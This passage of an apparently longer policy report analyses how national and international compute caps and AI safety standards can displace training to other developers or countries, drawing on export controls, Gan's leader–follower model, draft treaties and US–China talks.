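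A law that covered whole companies would stop the largest ones from moving work to uncovered training of their own. Suppose large companies use 80 units of compute, 50 for covered models and 30 for experiments and smaller models, and small companies use another 20. A model-based standard would initially leave 50 of the 100 units uncovered, including the large companies' 30, into which they could shift work. A company-based standard would leave only the small companies' 20 uncovered. But if it led large companies to give up 10 units under a hard cap, small companies that wanted more compute would still take all 10. Large companies might give up more compute than under the model-based standard, because the company-based one would raise the cost of 80 units instead of 50.

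## Do national caps and standards push training abroad?

A national cap or safety standard can increase training in other countries, but most of the evidence comes from export controls and data-centre policy. Chinese companies rented large numbers of chips abroad because US law kept those chips out of China. Published cases of a developer moving its training abroad to escape a safety standard are hard to find. If the leading country slows its own developers, foreign developers can slow down too, because they copy a lot from its models.

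### How training abroad can grow

Suppose the world has 150,000 AI chips, of which country A uses 100,000 and country B 50,000. A then caps its developers at 80,000.

A developer in country A might rent chips in country B to do training that A's cap forbids at home. This helps the developer only if A's rule depends on where the training takes place. If the cap counts all the compute that A's companies use anywhere, or a safety standard applies to every model sold in A, training in B doesn't avoid the rule. B also needs spare chips and electricity, and the developer has to gain more than the move costs. Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on electricity and water might similarly lead AI companies to move computation to countries with lower taxes.

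The 20,000 chips that A no longer uses might also go to B's own developers. This would increase training in B only if A lets the chips leave and B's developers wanted more chips than they could get and use the new ones for training. Because of the waterbed effect within A, a safety standard would free more chips only if it pushed A's demand below 80,000.

B's developers can also gain on A's without any extra chips, by continuing at the same pace while A's developers slow down. No compute moves in this case, and B's models are no more dangerous than they would have been otherwise. Total risk rises only if it matters which country is ahead, for instance because A would have used its more capable models to defend against B's.

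### Chinese developers and rented chips

US export controls on China caused the clearest movement of compute across borders. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced US AI chips as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its export rules in the early 2020s. An October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't specify whether this included renting. Chinese companies could no longer buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them in Malaysia.

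In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which uses SemiAnalysis data, Malaysia's data-centre capacity was due to grow from 100 megawatts (MW) in 2023 to about 3,500 MW in 2027, and ByteDance was expected to lease 628 MW of that, or about 18%. These projections from early 2025 measure electrical capacity, so they don't show how many chips are running or how many of those are training models. Some may run TikTok's recommendations.

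On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to close the rental route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so a company can't stay below the limit by spreading its work over several sites.

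The first reports suggest that Chinese developers had depended on this route. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. Export controls stopped the companies that lost access from buying the same chips at home, so the controls, rather than low prices in Malaysia, probably caused much of the renting there.

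The spare capacity is also some evidence that when a developer gives up chips, another user doesn't always take them immediately. But these reports appeared within weeks of the rule, and new customers may still come.

Safety standards would probably push less training abroad than the export controls did. Chinese companies couldn't get the chips at home at any price, whereas a developer can usually meet a safety standard by spending money or waiting. But the Chinese case shows that a company can use chips in another country without moving there.

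### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, after projections that they could use 12% of its electricity by 2030. It later allowed four new ones totalling 80 MW, and in 2024 it promised another 300 MW, according to CSIS. Meanwhile, companies built large data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state across the border. In the January 2025 podcast, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research organisation RAND, described a site there where a Chinese company operated a data centre next to a large cluster of Nvidia chips.

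The pause probably explains only a small part of the growth, though the pattern looks like displacement. All of Malaysia had only 100 MW in 2023, four years after the pause began, and most of the projected growth comes after Singapore had started approving data centres again. By then demand for AI was rising everywhere, and US export controls were sending Chinese customers to Malaysia. Even if Singapore had approved three times the 380 MW it allowed or promised, the extra 760 MW would be less than a quarter of Malaysia's projected growth.

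The pause may still have led some companies to build in Johor, where they could find land and power near Singapore's customers and cables. Estimates that separate this effect from the others are hard to find, and any that exist would cover all kinds of data centre, including those that do no AI training.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of national chip limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one of the rule's aims was to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and a few trusted countries. The rule divided the rest of the world into three groups.

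| Group | Examples | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Japan, United Kingdom, Australia | None |
| Most other countries | India, Malaysia, Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s or their equivalent per country through 2027, with higher limits for approved companies |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Almost no exports allowed |

A company from the middle group could apply for a higher limit if it met strict security standards and worked to cut its supply-chain ties with China. It could then install up to about 320,000 H100s or their equivalent by the end of 2027, more than six times the basic allowance for a whole country. A company gains chips by complying with such a standard, so the standard doesn't free compute for others the way a delay does.

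The rule also limited how much compute US companies could place abroad. At least 50% had to stay in the United States, and at least 75% had to stay in the United States and the 18 allies combined. No more than 7% could go to any one country in the middle group, so a company with a million chips could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia. It could still have moved up to half its compute to Japan or the United Kingdom to escape a US safety standard.

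Because the rule set no limit for the 18 allies, it could have moved data centres without reducing the world total. CSIS expected Australia in particular to attract projects meant for Malaysia, where Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment would probably have exceeded the 7% limit. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on US-controlled chips, but exempted models whose developers published the parameters. CSIS warned that this exemption gave developers a reason to publish, which would put their models beyond anyone's control.

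None of this happened. The rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but shortly before then BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

The new rule mainly regulates who uses the chips. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report monthly. The rule therefore does little to stop a US developer from training in Malaysia.

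### A slower leader leaves less to copy

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in December 2026 that Chinese developers would probably not overtake US ones if the United States slowed down, because much of their progress comes from following US developers. They train their models on the output of US models (distillation), adopt methods that US developers have already tested, and buy training data months later at a much lower price.

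Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's author would add two months to the gap because US companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

To estimate how much of China's progress depends on copying, ChinaTalk uses figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observed. The institute based its distillation estimate partly on DeepSeek's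 experiments, a kind of evidence ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce.

*China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times, gives a similar estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. As an example of distillation, the article reports that when DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

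ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety testing before release might not shrink the lead at all. If copying US models saves Chinese developers six months, and US companies delay each release by six more months, Chinese developers also have to wait six months longer for a model to copy.

A rough calculation with the institute's figures shows that the size of the compute limit matters a great deal. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling contributes equally to the 13-month lead, each is worth about three months. Halving the compute that US developers use for capability research would therefore shorten their lead by about three months. Cutting it from 64% of their compute, the figure for Larsen and Dean's example company, to the 5% that AI Futures Project suggests would shorten the lead by about 12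 months. Chinese developers would then have little left to copy, but the United States would also have almost no lead.

Not everyone thinks copying matters this much. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have made genuine innovations. The more of their progress is their own, the less they would slow down if the United States did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, because a follower still has to work out which methods succeed and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run while the leader moves on. This is a good reason to expect a follower to stay behind a leader that keeps advancing, but it doesn't apply if the leader stops.

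US companies are also trying to prevent others from copying their models. Anthropic says its latest measures have reduced the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. If the measures last, the US lead should grow towards 13 months, which would give the United States more time to slow down. But China would then depend less on US models, so a US slowdown would do less to slow China.

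AI Futures Project adds that US companies cannot yet protect their models against foreign governments. If the companies develop AI quickly with poor security, China could steal a very capable model soon after they build it. Slowing down while improving security might give the United States a larger lead.

There is no agreement on how large a lead the United States would need before it felt able to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, but nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

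### A model of a leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens when a leading country slows down and a follower does not. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper mainly asks how long two countries could keep up an agreement to pause. In the model, capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress has two parts:

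follower's monthly progress = own research + a fixed share of the gap to the leader.

The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models become more useful for research. The follower also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In the main version, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and stops once the follower is ahead.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the follower is 30 points behind. It gains 1 point a month through its own research and 4 through diffusion, which closes about 13% of the gap each month. The leader also gains 5 points a month, so the follower stays six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower doesn't cover the 30 points in six months, because it has less to learn as it gets closer. After six months it is still 9 points behind and gains only about 2 points a month. It catches up after about 12 months. Gan's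 formula for this simplified case is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*,

where *G* is the gap, *a* the follower's own research per month, and *d* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead permanently, though by less, if it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which adds 1 point a month in the example. If the leader slows from 5 points a month to 3, the gap falls towards 15 points. If it then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about eight months instead of 12.

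#### Where the 81% comes from

In Gan's main version, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Both assumptions come from AI Futures Project, which estimated a US lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. In the simplified version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight.

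AI Futures Project arrived at a figure of one year partly because it thought much of China's progress came from copying. The 81% therefore reflects that judgment and is not independent evidence for it. If the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

#### Why a safer leader can mean a more dangerous world

Gan also assumes that the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 at full speed, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. The danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety research accumulates. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The first country to reach 1 ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other's programme.

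Two of the rules Gan tests make the leader safer but raise global risk when a follower is racing. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which forces the leader to slow down whenever its models become too dangerous. The other is a delay, which lets the leader use models for AI research only once they are some months old. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the delay would lower it to 68%.

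| What the leader does | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if each country stays dangerous until it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
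| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

Both rules delay the leader most near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower keeps going and nearly catches up, so two very capable AI programmes exist side by side for longer, and one of them has done much less safety research. A fixed limit of 5% on capability research works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. A pause at the start works even better, because most of it passes before the follower's models are capable enough to be dangerous.

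This matters for current proposals such as a risk ceiling, which AI Futures Project considers the best of its options, partly because it slows development at the most dangerous stage. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models resembles the rule on older models, but Gan did not test Amodei's version.

However, this result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, so delaying the leader also makes the world safe later. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country reaches 1, as in the last column, neither rule raises global risk, and the rule on older models lowers it slightly. But every figure in that column is already so high that a rule could raise it very little. The pause also loses most of its benefit, with global risk at 94% instead of 29%.

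Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, and some of them strongly affect the results. If the leader needed 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best pause would leave global risk at 49%.

The model also leaves out chips that move abroad, since the follower's compute grows at the same rate whatever the leader does. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so if such chips gave the follower 21% more compute, its own research would be 10% faster. By a rough calculation, this would shorten the 12-month catch-up time in the simplified version, with a six-month lead, by a little over half a month. A government could lengthen the catch-up time by about the same amount by denying the follower 19% of its compute or slowing diffusion by 10%.

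## How do national standards work inside an international cap?

If two countries share a cap on compute, a safety standard in one can leave more compute for developers in the other, even if no chips cross the border. Whether this happens depends on who may use the compute the first country gives up.

### Two countries under one cap

In this invented example, countries A and B may together use 100 units of compute a year. A's developers use 60, of which 50 go to training that A's government plans to regulate and 10 to training it doesn't. B's developers use 40 and would like more. A then introduces a safety standard that reduces the regulated training's demand for compute by 10 units. For simplicity, the developers doing that training buy none of the 10 units back when permits get cheaper.

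| Design | A, covered | A, uncovered | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits that companies can trade across the border | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Fixed national quotas of 60 and 40 | 40 | 10 to 20 | 40 | 90 to 100 |
| Tradable permits, of which A retires 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Ceiling on each run, with no joint cap | 40 | 10 | 40 | 90 |

With tradable permits, B's developers buy all 10 units if they outbid A's uncovered developers. If both groups bid the same amount, they share the 10 units. The total is 100 in either case. A's standard doesn't cover B's extra training, though B may have its own standard.

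Under fixed quotas, B's developers can't use more than 40 units whatever happens in A. Any displacement stays in A, where uncovered developers can take up to 10 units. The quota also limits customer switching, because B's developers can't get more compute to serve customers who leave A's developers.

In the third design, A's government cancels 10 permits before anyone can buy them. Supply and demand fall by the same amount, so the price doesn't change and B's developers have no reason to use more. If A cancelled only 6, other users would take the remaining 4 and the total would be 94.

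If the international agreement limits each training run but sets no joint cap, A's standard frees no permits for B's developers to use. B's developers may still increase their compute from 40 units to 70, but they would have done so without A's standard. A's standard could still contribute to that growth if chips are scarce, because B's developers might buy or rent the chips that A's developers no longer need.

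### A stricter national cap inside the joint one

Suppose A caps its own developers at 50 units instead of introducing a standard. With tradable permits, A's companies sell their 10 spare permits to B, and the total stays at 100. Carmakers could have undone the Pavley limits in the same way. With fixed quotas, nobody may use the 10 units, so the total falls to 90. A national cap then works better than a standard, which would let A's uncovered developers use the compute that covered developers give up.

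The national cap also changes where compute goes when a later standard reduces covered training. Suppose A's 50 units consist of 40 covered and 10 uncovered, and its uncovered developers would use more if the national cap allowed it. If a standard reduces covered training by 5, those developers use the freed compute. The split in A becomes 35 covered and 15 uncovered, and B still uses 50. More training moves abroad only if A's total demand falls below 50. If it fell to 47, B's developers could buy the other 3 permits.

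If permits are tradable, a stricter national cap in country A moves some training abroad at first, but training displaced later stays in A. A's government may prefer this because it can extend its standard to uncovered developers in A but not to those in country B.

### A draft treaty that limits single runs

Most proposals for an international agreement limit the size or capability of individual models, so they resemble the fourth design. One of the most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

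The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without either |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train a model with that much compute while the ban lasted. People could keep using existing models.

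Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. This rule supports the limits on training by slowing large training runs on unmonitored chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training. Running nonstop at that rate, 16 would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

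The draft does not cap total training compute. If US regulators approved only half of the medium-sized runs that US developers proposed, Chinese developers would gain no extra approvals. They could use chips that US developers no longer wanted, but each of their runs would still have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. The displacement argument therefore hardly applies, though the number of permitted runs can grow unless the authorities refuse approval.

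Runs below 10²² FLOP remain uncovered, and they would become more capable as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run just under the lower threshold would be as capable as a run at the upper threshold is today. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced about two years' worth of these savings by itself.

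For this reason, the draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Countries that don't join leave a larger gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions, and as a last resort disrupt their AI projects by other means. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't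 yet exist.

Some earlier treaty proposals also set limits for individual models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one by Miotti and Wasil that would allow only a multinational consortium to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. In another, by Bilge, a joint laboratory would develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under either proposal, a company that trained less would not allow another company to train more.

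### Plan A and its shared ceiling

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and training happens only in audited data centres.

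*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, describes how the system would work before the pause. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move almost all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models there under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate.

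This too resembles the fourth design. If the United States held its companies below the shared ceiling, Chinese companies could still go up to the ceiling but no further. Joint control of the chip supply could create a waterbed effect if the two governments fixed the number of chips, but the accounts of Plan A describe licensing and inspection rather than a fixed total. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, each country would regulate its own companies while the others monitored them.

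The main gap is hidden chips. AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in huge data centres and sales records show where the others went. A country with 10 million chips could therefore hide about 150,000, three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries without special approval. AI Futures Project calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that a secret project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

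Other countries would join later as observers with little say, and would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. *Introducing Plan A* describes their membership as a nice gesture rather than a necessity, on the grounds that no other country can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues would disagree, because they expect a third country to catch up within a couple of years.

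*Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions about the scenario, mentions a version that would limit capability mainly by limiting compute, and suggests this would be easier to enforce. If the countries shared one compute limit, the two-country example would apply, and the governments would have to decide whether companies could trade their allowances across the border.

### Chips only for countries that join

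Another proposal, in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), borrows from the rules for nuclear power. Each country would regulate its largest training runs, and an international agency would certify the national rules. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' science advisers, explains that chips are an attractive control point because advanced AI needs them and governments can control where they go or build monitoring into them.

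Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in AI chip production have one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas internationally controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Membership rules can shift compute from uncovered to covered training, the reverse of the usual displacement. Suppose chipmakers produce 100 chips a year, and countries A, B and C buy 60, 30 and 10. If A and B join, C refuses, and the rules bar sales to non-members, the makers sell A and B the 10 chips C would have bought.

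However, certification only requires countries to meet a minimum standard. If A adopts a much stricter standard than the agency requires and its developers need 10 fewer chips, B's developers can buy those 10 when chips are scarce. The proposal then resembles the design with tradable permits. When chips are plentiful, the proposal has no waterbed effect because it doesn't cap total compute.

Countries that can make their own chips would lose less by staying out. China has companies that design and produce AI chips, so blocking chip imports would slow its training but not stop it. Chips that a country bought before the agreement would also keep working, and small training runs would still be possible. Belfield adds that the case for the system would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge chip clusters less important.

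### Chips that pile up during a pause

The designs so far concern who uses compute in a given year. A pause can also move training to a later year, because the chips remain and companies may keep adding new ones. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone trains with it. After a two-year pause, installed compute would be 16 times larger, so a run that would have taken eight months at the start would take about two weeks.

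*Additional research for Plan A* reports a criticism of Plan A from Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, who calls such a stockpile "dry tinder". The rules would keep a large amount of compute away from capability research, and companies could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. Arms agreements have broken down before. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after both countries had stopped fully observing it.

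The stockpile also makes cheating faster. In Gan's model, a follower that starts advancing secretly on the first day of a pause reaches the leader's frozen level in 12 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. The leader therefore has less time to detect the advance and respond.

#### How long an agreement can hold

Gan uses this shrinking window to calculate when an agreement stops being worthwhile. Each country can pause or advance, with these invented payoffs.

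| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other country doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Both countries would rather pause together than race, but either would gain most by cheating successfully. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches 32%, because

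0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5,

which is what the country gets by keeping the agreement. When cheating takes less time, inspectors must look more often to have the same 32% chance. At some point this costs each country more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause instead of a race.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
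| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

In the main version, cooperation can hold through month 18.9. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, a joint pause becomes safer and more valuable, and cooperation can hold through month 25.5. If monitoring instead costs half as much, the figure is 31.8 months, but the agreement doesn't fail after that because Gan's 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up.

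Delays in responding shorten these periods. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the main figure falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. Doubling the monitoring cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

An agreement between more equal countries is also harder to maintain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. In that case, no agreement could begin at the main monitoring cost. Tradable permits could therefore weaken an international agreement if a strict standard in the leading country shifted compute to the follower.

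#### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan warns that the dates follow from the chosen inputs and are not predictions of how long a treaty would last. One important assumption is that a country loses something decisive as soon as a rival overtakes its paused models. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's cheating would be no threat in the main version, because the leader does research much faster and would reach the final capability level first even if it ignored the cheating for the full 36 months.

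The payoffs are also based on milder dangers than Gan's own simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the governments believed that figure, the leader would at first prefer waiting to resuming the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. After about six months, safety research would have made a race less dangerous and the threat credible. Cooperation could therefore hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

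Plan A's pause would last five years, much longer than any of the periods in Gan's main examples. But Gan assumes a cheating country can use its whole research programme, while Plan A's inspections are meant to leave such a country with only its hidden chips. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with 1.5% of its usual compute would do its own research at about 12% of its usual speed. At that speed, the follower that took 12 months to catch a stopped leader in the simplified example would take about 26 months, even if copying continued as before. The agreement's strength depends heavily on whether inspectors can find 98.5% of the chips.

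### What a delay is worth

Postponing training can reduce risk even if all of it happens eventually, as long as people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate lowers the danger at each later level of capability by about 64%.

When both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the simulated chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 27%. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. Both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

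Scher and colleagues agree with AI Futures Project that delay is valuable, but disagree about when to pause. Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts, then uses it for safety research inside guarded data centres. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier because they doubt that such systems would be trustworthy or able to solve the safety problem quickly. An earlier pause also avoids creating dangerous models that could do harm without further training. But it gives up the help that more capable AI might provide, and Scher and colleagues would plan for a much longer halt.

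More chips would accumulate during a longer pause unless the agreement also limited production. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. Their draft instead keeps the chips and relies on inspection.

### Where US–China talks stand

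The United States and China have begun discussing AI risks, but neither government has announced talks on a compute cap. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit later that month, both governments announced regular talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

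Before a further meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When the presidents met on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent reported this on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it.

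The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Published accounts of its results are hard to find.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a system for reporting incidents rather than broad rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most that the present relationship allows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

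A cap would require much more, including declared chips, foreign inspectors and an agreed division of compute. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits later. The incident channel could be one of the first steps. For now, the two governments are far from sharing control over chips. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

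## Which rules prevent displacement?

A government can stop a safety standard from moving training to uncovered developers by taking the freed compute out of use, applying the standard to whoever gets it, or reserving it for something other than training. The table shows these remedies in the 100-unit market example, with a compliance cost of 10 per unit. As in the risk example, the standard lowers the risk of covered training from 1 to 0.6 per unit, and uncovered training has a risk of 2 per unit.

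| Rule | Covered training | Uncovered training | Not used for training | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 80 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Standard under a fixed cap | 75 | 25 | 0 | 95 |
| Standard with a minimum permit price of 8 | 72 | 22 | 6 | 87 |
| Standard, and the government retires 10 permits | 70 | 20 | 10 | 82 |
| Standard, and 10 units go to serving customers | 70 | 20 | 10 | 82, plus any risk from serving customers |
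| Standard for everyone under the cap | 100 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

### Retiring permits or setting a minimum price

To hold uncovered training at 20 units, the government has to retire 10 permits, because covered developers' demand at the old price fell by 10. This brings the permit price back to 10. Under the fixed cap, covered training falls by only 5 units because covered developers bought some permits back when the price dropped. If the government retired only 5 permits, the price would settle at 7.5 and uncovered training would still rise to 22.5 units.

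The permit price is therefore a better guide than the amount of covered training. A minimum price of 10 would produce the same result without a forecast, because ten permits would go unsold at the auction. If the government had given the permits away, it would have to buy ten back for a total of 100. A minimum price also avoids the timing problem of the EU's reserve.

The minimum permit price has to rise with demand. Suppose uncovered developers want 20 more units at every price, which raises the permit price to 20 before the standard begins. The standard then lowers the price to 15, so a minimum of 10 has no effect, and uncovered developers take all 5 units that covered developers give up. Demand for AI compute has grown so fast that a minimum written into law could soon be too low. Published proposals for a minimum price on compute permits are hard to find, so a government would have little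 to guide it.

If a chip shortage limits total compute, the government has no permits to retire. It could pay to keep the freed chips idle, which would be expensive, or tell their owner what to use them for.

### Applying the standard to everyone under the cap

If uncovered developers must also comply at a cost of 10 per unit, permits become free and the split stays at 80 to 20. The government bears the cost, because its permit revenue falls from 1,000 to zero.

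This remedy gives the lowest total risk in the table, but only because the example assumes that the standard makes the newly covered training 40% safer too. If the standard didn't make that training any safer, total risk would be 88, and retiring permits would work better. A standard written for large runs might well do little to make small ones safer.

The company-based law that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would prevent some displacement, but companies below its spending threshold could still use the compute that larger ones give up.

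### Permits weighted by risk

Another approach is to make riskier training use up more of the cap. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed this in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* in February 2026.

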